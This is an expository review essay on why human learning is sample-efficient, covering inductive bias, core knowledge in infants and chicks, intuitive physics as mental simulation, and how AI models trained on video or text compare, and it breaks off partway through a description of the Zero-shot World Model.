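# What makes human learning efficient: candidate ingredients from cognitive science, and whether AI systems need them

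## What human learning efficiency is, and what would count as explaining it

People learn words, tools, causes and games from little experience. Researchers measure this as sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Developmental psychologists and cognitive scientists have proposed many explanations for children's high sample efficiency. AI researchers also study the question, because the systems they train usually need far more data.

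Language gives the clearest comparison. By age three, a child has heard at most 30 to 40 million words, according to Frank's *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026). A language model is a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights) that learns to predict the next word of a text. Developers start it with random weights and now routinely train it on trillions of words. To compare the two on similar amounts of language, Frank trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, from scratch on 24 million words of transcribed conversation with children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. He compared the model with parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say.

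Frank found that children's word learning sped up with age, while GPT-2's did not speed up with more training. In Frank's model of vocabulary growth, the odds that a child says a given word rise in proportion to age raised to a power, κ. If κ is 1, each hour of overheard speech counts for as much as the one before. Frank's estimates for the children ran from 10.6 to 13.3, which means that a 10% increase in age roughly triples the odds, whereas κ = 1 would raise them by 10%. For GPT-2, κ stayed close to 1, even when Frank trained a series of networks on increasingly large samples. Frank estimated the children's κ by fitting the model to parents' reports, and ran no experiment that could isolate a cause. Memory and processing speed also improve over those years, so some of the acceleration may come from a maturing brain and some from children using the language they already know to learn more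 of it.

In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) tested whether children learn efficiently because they get better data. They trained two kinds of network on 29 million words of speech to children and compared them with networks trained on subtitles, Wikipedia, artificial dialogues and a mixed collection. Speech to children had no special value, and presenting it in order of the children's ages made no difference. They conclude that the advantage probably lies in how the child learns, but they tested only transcripts, and a child also sees, touches and gets answers. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard and found acceptable progress on grammar, but slower progress on meaning and knowledge of the world than with artificially generated text. The lack of visual input can't fully explain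 this, because blind children learn language largely without trouble, as Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024) point out in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*.

### Why a bias saves data

A parent at the zoo points at an animal and says "ibex". The word could mean that kind of animal, this one animal, its horns, or anything brown. All of these fit what the child saw and heard, and many would still fit after more data of the same sort. To prefer one, the child needs an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data.

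Bayes' rule shows how much a bias is worth. Write P(h) for the learner's confidence in a hypothesis h before seeing the data d, and P(d | h) for how probable the data would be if h were true. The confidence afterwards is

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) P(h′),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses h′ that the learner considers. With two hypotheses this reduces to multiplication: the new odds are the old odds times the ratio of the two probabilities of the data. Suppose that each use of "ibex" is twice as probable under the right meaning as under its main rival. A child who starts at even odds reaches 16 to 1 after four uses. A child who starts at 1 to 1,024 against the right meaning needs fourteen. The bias has saved ten observations, and it would have cost ten had it pointed the other way.

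Learning theory has a rougher calculation that doesn't need any probabilities for the hypotheses. Suppose the learner has a finite list H of candidate rules, one of which is true, and picks any rule that agrees with all m examples it has seen. Suppose also that the examples come at random from the same source as the later cases on which the rule will be judged. Now take a bad rule, one that errs on more than a fraction ε of cases. The chance that it agrees with m random examples is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). To keep that chance below δ, it is enough that

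m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With ε and δ both set to 0.05, the learner must have a 95% chance of ending up with a rule that is right at least 95% of the time. If twenty yes-or-no choices define the possible rules, there are 2^20 rules, or a little over a million, and about 337 examples are enough. If the learner already knows what kind of rule to expect (psychologists call such an abstract belief an overhypothesis) and only 32 candidates remain, about 129 examples are enough.

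This is a loose worst-case bound. A learner whose list contained only the true rule would need no examples, yet the formula still gives 60. The saving also grows slowly, since dividing the list by more than thirty thousand removes only about three fifths of the examples. A shorter list alone would not let anyone learn from one or two examples. But the bound assumes that examples arrive at random, which is often not the case for children. If the learner can choose its own questions, and each answer rules out half of the remaining rules, then twenty questions are enough to find one rule in a million. A teacher who picks informative examples can do something similar. So exploration and teaching could save data in a way that a good initial bias does not.

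A short list of possible rules is a poor model of a neural network. A network can represent an enormous range of rules, and what it learns depends less on the limits of that range than on soft biases toward some rules within it. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) stress this in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, in a discussion of what language models mean for linguistics, and add that it surprised even learning theorists. The mathematics can include these biases if we give every rule a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to 1, and allow each bad rule a share δP(h) of the total risk instead of an equal share. The term ln|H| then becomes ln(1/P(h)). A rule with weight 1/32 needs the same 129 examples as before, however many other rules the network can represent. Researchers can't simply read these weights off a large network, so they infer its biases from what it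 learns easily and what it learns slowly.

A learner can also acquire its biases. Meta-learning is learning across many tasks so that the next one is quicker to learn, and it may partly explain why the children Frank describes learn faster over time.

### Data for building a model and data for a new task

Claims that AI is inefficient often mix two quantities: the data used to build a model and the data the finished model needs for a new task. A language model may train on trillions of words and then use a made-up word correctly after reading a single definition. This is called in-context learning, in which the model uses information in its input without any change to its weights. Frank notes that in-context learning typically appears only after far more training data than children receive.

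The best-known example of the mixture is the Atari game Frostbite, where the player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compared human players with the Deep Q-Network, or DQN, on this game. The DQN used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and penalties which actions to take. A professional games tester had about two hours of practice. The DQN had about 924 hours of play and replayed each moment about eight times during training, but it scored less than a tenth as much as the tester. Later variants reached 96% of the human score, also with a great deal of play.

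A reviewer of the paper objected that the person and the DQN were not doing the same task, because the person came to Frostbite after years of experience with games, objects and goals, while the DQN had to learn to see. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that their point was that people learn so fast because they never start from scratch. The reply is fair, but it means that comparing two hours with 924 sets a person's data for one new task against everything the network ever saw. The gap shows how much prior knowledge helps, but it can't show that the human brain extracts more from each hour of experience.

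Go allows a somewhat cleaner comparison, since both sides had to learn the game starting from its rules. Lake and colleagues estimate that the champion Lee Sedol had played around 50,000 games in his life, and that AlphaGo, the program that beat him, had effectively learned from 100 million or more. That is at least two thousand times as many, although Lee could also draw on a lifetime of other experience.

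For language, the size of the gap depends on which people and which models are compared. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) reports on a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. It estimates that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13, and that typical models are trained on three to four orders of magnitude more. Hu and colleagues' report on the following year's competition puts the gap at five to six orders of magnitude for the models of that time. Both figures cover the text used to train a model, not the number of examples a trained model needs to learn a new word.

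It makes more sense to treat what a child inherits from evolution as inductive bias than as data. A child can inherit a way of learning and perhaps some initial knowledge, but not its ancestors' experiences. Some defenders of neural networks argue that evolution should count as an immense period of training for humans, but nobody knows how to convert it into words or hours of play.

### The list of candidate ingredients

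Lake and colleagues published the classic statement of the research programme in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2017, where it appeared with 27 commentaries. They begin with two abilities that appear early in life, which they call "start-up software". The first, intuitive physics, is the expectation that objects persist, hold together and don't pass through one another. The second, intuitive psychology, is the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs.

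The rest of the list concerns what people do with experience. They build causal models, which represent how the things they observe came about. They build these models compositionally, from parts and relations they already know, so someone who sees an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle can understand it as wheels, a platform, a post and handlebars. They also learn to learn. Because reasoning with rich models is slow, Lake and colleagues add fast pattern recognition, which neural networks excel at, to guess the results of that reasoning.

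Frostbite shows how these would work together. A new player immediately sees objects instead of coloured dots, assumes that touching a bird or a fish will do something good or bad, and can learn that birds are dangerous just by watching an experienced player avoid them. With practice, the player develops a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next, including what would follow from an action. Lake and colleagues point out that the player could then use the same model to pursue a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by only a little. The DQN had no such model. It had learned directly which action to take for the usual score, so a new goal would have required more training. The paper's claim that people can switch goals with little or no new learning is a conjecture, but a plausible one.

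They take no position on whether the ingredients are innate. An ability that a baby learns in its first months can speed up all later learning, just as an inborn one can.

Several commentators thought the list paid too little attention to learning from other people. Tessler, Goodman and Frank (2017) argued in *Avoiding frostbite* that machines must be able to learn from others, because this speeds up learning and lets knowledge accumulate over generations beyond what anyone could find out in a lifetime. In a small example from the original paper, two of its authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched or beat the professional's average score within 20 minutes of practice, though the trial was informal and both players had a stake in the paper's theory. Clegg and Corriveau (2017) argued in *Children begin with the same start-up software* that culture shapes even the core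 abilities early in a child's development. In another commentary, Oudeyer added curiosity, embodiment and the child's own choice of goals.

### Three tests for an ingredient

A list of plausible ingredients doesn't by itself explain why human learning is efficient, because children have many traits that machines lack, and most of them probably don't help with learning. We therefore need to ask three questions about each candidate.

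*Do people have it early?* An ability that appears at age ten can't explain how toddlers learn words. One that infants already have is available for later learning, and Lake and colleagues think it is more likely to be a foundation for that learning. But early appearance doesn't show that the ability is used this way. An infant may stare longer at an impossible event because it violates their expectations, yet not use those expectations to learn anything else.

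*Does adding or removing the ingredient change how much data the learner needs?* This question matters most for efficiency, but it is the hardest to answer for people because researchers can't remove an ability such as intuitive physics from a child. They can instead change a task so that the ability no longer applies, and measure how much slower people become. With machines, they can compare versions of the same learner with and without the ingredient, using equal amounts of data. A higher final score is not enough to show that the ingredient reduces the need for data, because a larger network or more computation can also raise the score. Hu and colleagues found that entries in their competition that used more computation tended to do better, even though the rules limited the data.

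*Do current systems lack it, or have they acquired a working equivalent?* Answers to this question go out of date. In 2016 Lake and colleagues wrote that machines lagged strikingly behind people in language; ten years later Futrell and Mahowald take it as obvious that one can hold a long and coherent conversation with a leading language model. A working equivalent can differ internally from the human version, but it should carry over to new cases. Lake and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts how balls bounce in a box. If it has learned something like Newton's mechanics, it should also be able to handle more balls and a differently shaped box. A system that passes such a test may still have needed an enormous amount of training, in which case it has the ability but doesn't explain how a child acquires it with so little.

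An ingredient could do well on all these criteria and still not be necessary for general agency, the ability to pursue goals across many unfamiliar settings without people preparing the system for each task. Lake and colleagues restrict their argument to AI inspired by human thought, and they grant that engineers may reasonably ignore the human case. In a footnote, they quote a well-known textbook remark that artificial flight succeeded once the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics.

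## Core knowledge: what infants expect of objects, number and agents

The earliest abilities on Lake and colleagues' list are expectations about objects and people. Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, has done much of the research on these expectations. Her core knowledge hypothesis is that infants start with a few specialised systems for representing different kinds of thing, and that children build their later concepts from these systems.

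In *Core knowledge* (2007), Spelke and Kinzler described four systems: one for objects, one for agents and their actions, one for number and one for the layout of space. They thought there might be a fifth for social partners. In *What Babies Know* (2022), Spelke counts six, adding the social system and one for the forms that distinguish kinds of objects.

The object system is the best studied. Its principles are cohesion (an object moves as one connected whole), continuity (it travels along an unbroken path) and contact (objects don't affect each other at a distance). It can track only about three objects at a time. Infants apply different principles to agents. They expect agents to pursue goals efficiently, and they can treat something as an agent even if it has no face.

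The number system is approximate. Newborns who hear a series of syllables look longer at a picture with a matching number of objects, but only if the matching and non-matching numbers are far apart, such as 4 and 12 rather than 4 and 8. By six months, infants can tell apart numbers in a 2:1 ratio, and adults can do so at ratios between 1.15:1 and 1.3:1.

Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, calls a cognitive system "core" if it works from birth, automatically and unconsciously, and is also found in other animals. Such a system represents things that nobody can see directly, such as an object's solidity or an action's goal, and works the same way throughout life, whatever a person comes to believe. Its limits help researchers recognise it in different groups. Adults can follow three or four moving objects at once, but lose track of things that break the rules of cohesion and continuity.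 The Munduruku, an Amazonian people with no counting routine, compare large numbers as accurately as educated French adults. The number system fits the claim of constancy less well than the object system does, because its precision improves through childhood and with mathematics lessons.

These systems would save data by ruling out hypotheses before the child has seen anything. Suppose a toy car rolls behind a sofa and a toy car rolls out at the other end. A learner with no assumption of continuity has to consider that the first car vanished and a second one appeared. An infant who assumes continuity treats them as the same car and can combine what both glimpses show. A child who already divides the scene at the zoo into whole objects has fewer possible meanings of "ibex" to consider. Spelke and Kinzler think core systems help children learn words, counting and maps in this way.

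There is more evidence that infants have these systems than that the systems speed up learning. In studies of number, short training with approximate numbers has sometimes improved children's symbolic arithmetic. But Spelke reports that preschool activities that exercised only the approximate number system brought no lasting benefit for learning mathematics at school. A core system can also lead children to ignore useful information. Toddlers who have lost their bearings in a rectangular room look for a hidden object by the distances and directions of the walls, and ignore a brightly coloured wall that they could use to identify the correct corner.

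### Reading expectations from looking time

Much of the evidence about infants comes from measuring how long they look at things. In violation-of-expectation tests, researchers use an infant's surprise at an impossible event to infer what it expected.

Spelke describes an experiment that she and three colleagues published in 1995. Infants saw two screens with a gap between them. An object appeared from behind one screen, then one appeared from behind the other, repeatedly, but nothing crossed the gap. When the experimenters removed the screens, infants looked longer if there was only one object. A single object could have done this only by jumping from one screen to the other, so the longer look suggests that the infants had expected two.

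Fei Xu and Susan Carey used a single wide screen instead. A toy duck and a child's shoe appeared in turn at opposite ends, never both at once. When the screen came away, 10-month-olds showed no sign of expecting two objects. They had looked longer at the duck and shoe appearing in turn than at two identical shoes doing the same, so they had noticed the difference, but they didn't use it to count objects. Spelke's hypothesis predicts this sort of limit, since the object system tracks things by their paths and pays little attention to what they look like.

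Babies also look longer at anything new, so a long look might mean only that they haven't seen something before. In the two-screen experiment, though, the infants had seen only one object at a time. If they were responding only to novelty, they should have looked longer at two objects side by side, but they looked longer at one.

An experiment with agents answers the objection more directly. Three-month-olds repeatedly watched a hand reach over a barrier to an object, which lit up when touched, until they lost interest. The experimenters then removed the barrier. Infants looked longer at the same roundabout reach, which was now inefficient, than at a direct one, even though they had already seen the roundabout reach many times. The effect disappeared when the experimenters altered the video so that the object lit up without contact.

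These controls rule out the simplest version of the novelty objection, but a long look still shows only that something caught the infant's interest. Spelke makes this point about studies in which infants look longer at a helpful character, since the helper may just have done something more interesting. It is therefore important that other behaviour supports the same conclusion. Simpler reaching tasks, for example, found signs that babies understand that hidden objects still exist (object permanence) before they are eight or nine months old. Jean Piaget had concluded that they don't understand this until that age, because younger babies don't search for hidden objects.

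Even a perfect measure of surprise couldn't show whether the expectation is inborn, because a three-month-old has been awake for hundreds of hours and may have learned how objects behave. Spelke's book drew 25 published commentaries, and according to her *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know* (2024), the origins of knowledge were among the disputed questions. In *How do babies come to know what babies know?* (2024), Moore and Lewkowicz praise her collection of evidence but criticise her account of where the knowledge comes from.

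### Chicks that grow up in artificial worlds

Researchers can control everything a chick sees, which nobody can do with a human baby. A chick can walk soon after it hatches, and it imprints on an object it sees early on, becoming attached to that object and trying to stay near it. So a researcher can hatch a chick in darkness, raise it in a chamber whose walls are video screens, then hide that object and see where the chick goes.

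*Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (Wood, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on whether chicks expect hidden objects to persist. In the first, eight chicks spent four days with one virtual object in a room where nothing ever blocked their view of it. Then two virtual screens rose from the floor, and the object moved behind one and stayed there for two minutes. All eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen in the first minute. In a harder version, a screen slid to the middle of the room, covered the object and carried it back to the side. Seven of the eight still went to the right place. None had seen an object disappear behind another before testing began.

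In the second experiment, four chicks grew up in a world where object permanence was false. Whenever the object went behind one screen, it came out from behind the other. These chicks saw thousands of such events and no normal ones, while four others grew up with normal events. In the test, the object went behind a screen and stayed hidden. All eight chicks waited mostly by the screen where it had disappeared, including the four that had only seen it come out from behind the other screen.

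In Bayesian terms, these chicks had so little initial confidence in teleportation that thousands of observations didn't change their behaviour. Their bias didn't help them in a world where objects teleported perfectly predictably, but in the real world a chick with this bias wouldn't have to learn about hidden objects at all.

The experiment is small, with four chicks in the crucial group, though all four behaved the same way. The second result may also have a simpler explanation, that chicks just go to where they last saw the object. The sliding screen in the first experiment counts against this, because the object was last visible in the middle of the room. However, Wood and colleagues didn't run that harder test on the chicks from the teleporting world.

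Experience does matter in other ways. Wood and colleagues note that chicks develop impaired object permanence if they grow up seeing objects move in a jerky, discontinuous way. Violations of object permanence that happen out of the chick's sight do not have this effect.

### The same input for a chick and a neural network

To investigate whether chicks need inborn knowledge of objects to learn so much from so little, Justin Wood's laboratory gave a neural network the same visual experience as a chick. For *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), the researchers raised chicks with a single object, rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine, and trained vision transformers on simulated images of what the chicks would have seen. A vision transformer is a general-purpose network that cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate, without any built-in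 concept of an object.

The networks matched the chicks at recognising the object from new angles. This result challenges the common view that such networks need far more data than brains do. At least for this task, much of the apparent difference in efficiency may come from comparing animals and networks that had different experiences. The comparison still isn't exact, because the researchers trained the part that reads out the network's answer on labelled examples, which the chicks didn't have.

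From this kind of comparison, Pandey, Lee and colleagues propose in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* that visual systems are "space-time fitters", which gradually adapt to whatever patterns the newborn's surroundings contain. That idea is hard to reconcile with the teleporting-object result, since chicks that simply fitted their surroundings should have learned to go to the other screen. But recognising an object from a new angle is a different ability from expecting a hidden one to persist, and the first could depend mostly on learning after hatching while the second is already in place.

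An expectation that is present at hatching isn't necessarily specified by the genes. Wood and colleagues point out that waves of spontaneous activity pass over the retina before the eyes open. Like objects, these waves are bounded, hold together and move along continuous paths. Developing brains strengthen connections between cells according to the timing of their activity. The researchers speculate that a brain that learned from the waves in this way could expect objects to persist before it ever saw one, and that this expectation might become fixed if the learning happened during a critical period. If they are right, the chick learns object permanence from training data that its own nervous system produces.

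### Innate content and innate learning machinery

*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "innate". Innate content is a concept or representation that the learner starts with, such as the idea of an object that persists. Innate machinery is a way of learning: the structure of the network, what it predicts and how it changes when a prediction is wrong. Either can act as an inductive bias. A learner with the right machinery might acquire the concept of an object so quickly that it looks inborn.

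Aw and colleagues built a network to test what machinery alone can achieve. The network receives one full frame of a video and 10% of the next frame, less than half a second later, and must predict the rest. That sample is too small to show what things look like, so the network has to take their appearance from the first frame and use the sample to infer what moved. To find an object afterwards, the researchers shift one small patch of the image and check which other parts the network predicts will move with it.

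The researchers trained the model on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 young children, equal to about three months of waking life. It picked out whole objects about as well as some systems trained on human-labelled images, and it did about as well on most tasks when trained on only 132 hours from a single child. A different kind of network trained on the same children's videos did much worse on a test of simple physical interactions, so the learning method made a large difference.

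This is good evidence that a learner can pick up cohesion from as much visual experience as a child gets, without starting from a concept of an object. But the researchers did build in some content, the rule that whatever moves together counts as one object, and a baby would have to get that rule from somewhere. The test also left out object permanence, because the network compares only two frames and can't keep track of something that has been out of sight for longer, so the result doesn't explain what the chicks did.

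### How AI models do on tests of early abilities

Developmental tests for AI models instead check whether models already trained on enormous amounts of data have these abilities. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, tested 230 multimodal models, language models that can also take in images. Their 1,503 questions about pictures and videos cover 12 abilities. In one question, a ball goes under a cup, the cups are shuffled, and the model has to say where the ball is.

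People averaged about 87%. The best model was OpenAI's o1, with 75%. It is a reasoning model, which means that its developers trained it to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, scored 69%. Their results varied a great deal from one ability to the next (all figures are percentages):

| Ability | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 88 | 53 | 57 |
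| Seeing what others see | 92 | 43 | 55 |
| Understanding what others want | 82 | 85 | 88 |
| Using tools | 92 | 97 | 98 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models do well on abilities that children develop late and badly on those they develop early. This conclusion depends on when each ability is thought to develop. Li and colleagues follow Piaget's stages and put understanding what others want in the last one, whereas Spelke puts understanding goals among the core systems, with evidence from three-month-olds. On Spelke's account, the models are good at one early ability and poor at another. The human scores also can't come from infants, because infants couldn't have answered the written questions.

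Larger models were better overall, but size helped much less with the early abilities. On seven of the nine abilities that Li and colleagues class as lower-level, scores rose significantly less with size than on the higher-level ones, and larger models were worse at judging what others see. Training models to reason didn't help much either. On ten of the 12 abilities, reasoning models did not differ significantly from similar models without that training.

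The researchers tested whether correct answers reflected understanding by altering the pictures in 45 questions so that the opposite answer became correct. A model that understands the principle should get both versions right. Almost no models did equally well on both. Some of the largest, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals but scored below chance on the altered versions, which suggests that they had answered from familiarity with similar pictures.

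Those models date from 2025 or earlier. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT 5.3 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, on six tasks that 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 had taken in Colombia, Canada and Germany. Larger models were again more accurate, and did fairly well on vocabulary, sentences and mathematics. GPT 5.3 got every mathematics question in the analysis right. But every model scored close to chance (50%) on mental rotation, which involves deciding which of two shapes is a rotated version of another and which is its mirror image. Even the commercial models had trouble finding the missing picture in a visual pattern.

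By mid-2026, scale had thus closed much of the gap in language and arithmetic but little of the gap in mental rotation. The mental rotation task isn't a direct test of core knowledge, since the children were at least five and rotating shapes isn't one of Spelke's systems. Tan and colleagues also capped the commercial models' output, which may have lowered the scores of those that reason at length.

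A model's score may depend as much on the format of the test as on the model's ability. Dhole (2026), in *BabyReasoningBench*, turned 19 classic tasks from developmental psychology into written multiple-choice questions, and considers most of them trivial for leading models in this form. Some of the tasks appear in many books and web pages, so a model might know the answer without working it out. Still, a model can do well on a written question about a hidden object and badly on a video of one. Part of the problem may be connecting what it knows to what it sees. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that adding a short description of the relevant concept to the question raised accuracy by more than six percentage points.

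Dhole gave the written questions to two small models trained on roughly as much language as a child hears. The model trained on 10 million words averaged 52%, and the one trained on 100 million averaged 54%. With more training text, the score rose from 64% to 100% on physical causes and effects but fell from 82% to 18% on working out causal structure. Each task had only 11 questions, so one answer changes a score by nine points and the swings on single tasks don't mean much. The averages are more informative, and ten times as much text barely improved them. This gives little reason to think that a child could get these abilities from overheard language alone.

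## Intuitive physics: mental simulation and models trained on video

An infant with core knowledge expects objects to persist and not to pass through one another, but these expectations aren't enough to predict whether a stack of plates will fall, which adults can often see at a glance. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that people use a mental version of a physics engine, the software that video games use to calculate how objects move. If they are right, people can answer new questions about unfamiliar scenes without having seen examples of each kind, because the same rules of motion apply to all.

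### A physics engine in the head

A physics engine starts from a description of a scene, uses simple rules to predict where everything will be a moment later, and repeats that step until it reaches the outcome. Battaglia and colleagues suggest that the mental version runs the scene several times because people can't see exactly where every object is. Each run starts from slightly different positions and adds a small random push.

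Suppose someone looks at a tower of ten blocks and mentally simulates it four times. In two runs the tower stands. In another run six blocks fall, and in the last run eight do. To answer the question "Will this tower fall?", the researchers' model takes the average proportion of blocks that fell:

(0 + 0.6 + 0 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.35.

The tower fell in half of the runs, but the model counts fallen blocks instead of runs, so losing one block matters less than a complete collapse. The model can also use the same four runs to predict other outcomes, such as the direction of the fall. If most of the fallen blocks landed on the left, it predicts a fall to the left.

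Four runs give only a rough answer. The variance of an average of n runs is a single run's variance divided by n. In this example the standard error is about 0.2, and reducing it to 0.04 would take about a hundred runs. Battaglia and colleagues used the same relationship to estimate how many simulations people run. People's answers varied about as much as they would if each came from three to seven simulations, and that many simulations were enough to come close to the predictions of a model that ran many more.

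In the first experiment, 13 people rated 60 towers on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average ratings correlated at 0.92 with the model's output, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but at only 0.64 with what would actually happen to the towers. One tower would stand, but it was so delicately balanced that almost any small change would topple it. The model predicted that it would almost certainly fall, and people rated it as one of the least stable.

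The researchers fitted the model's uncertainty about positions and the size of its pushes to these ratings, which makes a high correlation easier to get. But they kept the same settings when they asked people which way a tower would fall, and the model's answer was within 45 degrees of people's average answer for 89% of towers. In the hardest experiment, people imagined someone bumping a table and judged whether more red or more yellow blocks would fall off. The correlation between the model's judgments and people's was 0.89, and it dropped to 0.68 when the model left out obstacles fixed to the table's edges. A rival model based on features such as a tower's height did worse in every experiment, even though the researchers fitted it separately to each one.

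Practice and feedback didn't improve people's ratings, and ten new people who got no feedback gave almost the same ratings. Participants evidently already had the knowledge they needed, which fits Lake and colleagues' argument that people learn new tasks quickly because they don't start from scratch. The experiments can't show where that knowledge came from, since the participants were adults and the model used an ordinary physics engine whose rules programmers had written.

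Some evidence comes from an experiment with 12-month-olds, described in Davis and Marcus's *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* (2015). The babies watched objects bounce around inside a container with holes. A screen then hid the inside, and after a delay one object came out. The less probable that object's exit was according to a model, the longer the babies looked. The model's objects moved at random instead of following Newton's laws, so the result shows that babies are sensitive to how likely a physical event is, but not that they have a full physics engine.

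### Objections to the simulation account

Davis and Marcus accept that people sometimes simulate, but think that simulation is only a small part of physical reasoning. They note that people can do well at one task and badly at another even when the physics is the same. For example, people are poor at drawing the path of a swinging pendulum bob after someone cuts the string, but much better at placing a bucket to catch it. If people used a mental simulation to place the bucket, the same simulation should also help them draw the path.

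In another experiment, people decided which of two glasses filled to the same height, one narrow and one wide, would have to tilt further before the water poured out. Of the 20 people who answered without picturing the glasses, 19 were wrong, but people who imagined tilting them did much better. This suggests that people can simulate but don't always do so.

People can sometimes predict physical events without simulating them. When people predicted which of two targets a bouncing ball would reach first, a simulation model fitted most of their answers. But in some layouts the ball had to reach one target before the other whatever path it took, and people reached the answer much earlier than the model did. Battaglia and colleagues also found signs that people fall back on simpler rules when a simulation would take too much time and precision.

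In *Broken Physics*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2020) found a kind of error that is harder to explain. In three experiments with 60, 180 and 100 participants, people rated two physical events happening together as more likely than one of them happening. Someone who counts simulated runs shouldn't make this mistake, because every run with both events is also a run with the first. Using new runs for each question could reverse the ranking by chance, but not consistently. *Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021) reports that people also often lose track of which object is which, and that they predict events in the wrong order.

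*Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning* defends the simulation account by proposing that people simulate only the parts of a scene they consider relevant. A question that mentions a second object might prompt them to simulate it, while a question about the first object alone might not. A model built on this idea fits the errors closely. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* also found the errors in some new tasks but not in others. Partial simulation is plausible, but it is hard to refute unless the theory also predicts what people will leave out.

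Learning efficiency depends more on how general people's physical knowledge is than on whether it takes the form of a simulation. *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability* describes a long-standing theory that people learn rules from experience and apply them to scenes that look similar. Someone who sees a half-supported cup fall off a table might expect a half-supported plate to fall too. If rules are tied closely to appearance, a learner needs many of them. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* points out that rules could be as flexible as simulation if they described physical behaviour common to many kinds of scene.

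### Networks that learn from video

Computer scientists have also tried to train networks to learn physical expectations from video. In 2022 a team at DeepMind that included Battaglia published PLATO, a network trained on computer-generated videos of simple moving objects. In violation-of-expectation tests, its prediction errors were larger for impossible events than for possible ones, even after training on as little as 28 hours of video. But the researchers had given it images already divided into objects, and similar networks that didn't represent objects separately did much worse. PLATO was therefore better evidence that an inductive bias toward objects helps than that networks can learn physical expectations without one.

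V-JEPA, a network from Meta, has no such help. It learns from ordinary videos by predicting an abstract description of their hidden parts instead of every pixel. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested it without further training. They showed it pairs of videos that were identical except for one impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears. They measured the network's surprise by its prediction error, which should be higher for the impossible video.

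V-JEPA got 98% of pairs right on an early benchmark of this kind, IntPhys, where guessing would give 50%. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) then built a harder benchmark, *IntPhys 2*, with 1,416 videos. The new scenes look more realistic, the camera often moves, and objects can stay hidden for longer. The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick in its way, and either continues straight or changes course. The ball can continue straight only if there is no brick, so a model can't identify the impossible videos from the ball's movement alone.

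The best scores that Bordes and colleagues obtained in mid-2025 were as follows (in percent):

| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98 | 54 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87 | 58 |
| Cosmos 4B (video prediction) | 85 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (multimodal language model) | 56 | 56 |
| People | not tested | 96 |

V-JEPA scored nearly perfectly on the first benchmark but did worse on more complex scenes. Newer models may do better, but these results show that success on a simple test can be a poor guide to performance on harder ones.

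A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned no physics. The video models could process only a few seconds at a time, often just 16 frames, so the frames showing the object before it was hidden may no longer have been in their input. The human score also came from a majority vote of three people who had first watched ten normal videos, more than the multimodal models of the time could process together.

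Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, tested whether the models had been trained on the wrong kind of video. They trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA 2, which was trained on more than three thousand times as much video, scored 52% in their test, and a version trained on 128 hours of online tutorials scored 54%.

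Su and colleagues suggest that video alone may not be enough, and that children may learn physics partly by relating their own movements to what they see. This is plausible, but every model scored close to chance, so the test can't show which training video is better. The dataset is also small, with at most 194 hours of video from any one child, less than three weeks of waking life.

### The Zero-shot World Model

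Aw and colleagues got much better results from children's video with a different way of learning, though on easier tests. Their network is the Zero-shot World Model (ZWM), introduced in the section on core knowledge. "Zero-shot" means that it performs a task without being trained on it or given examples of it.

If f₁ and f₂ are the two video frames and Ψ is the network, its prediction of the second frame is

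f̂₂ = Ψ(f₁, 10% of f₂).

Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and real pixels. Each frame has 1,024 patches, and a few of them contain most of the information about what moved. In one test, revealing ten patches of the second frame reduced the error on the hidden patches by 65%, and revealing 10% of the patches reduced it by 90%. As a result, changing one patch changes the network's prediction for everything it has learned to associate with that patch.

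The researchers use this to find out what the network has learned. They make a small change to its input (perturb), check how its prediction differs from the original one (compare), and turn the difference into an answer (aggregate). The tasks build on one another:

- *Motion.* They add a white dot to a point in the first frame and run the network with and without it. The place where the two predictions differ most is where the point has moved to.
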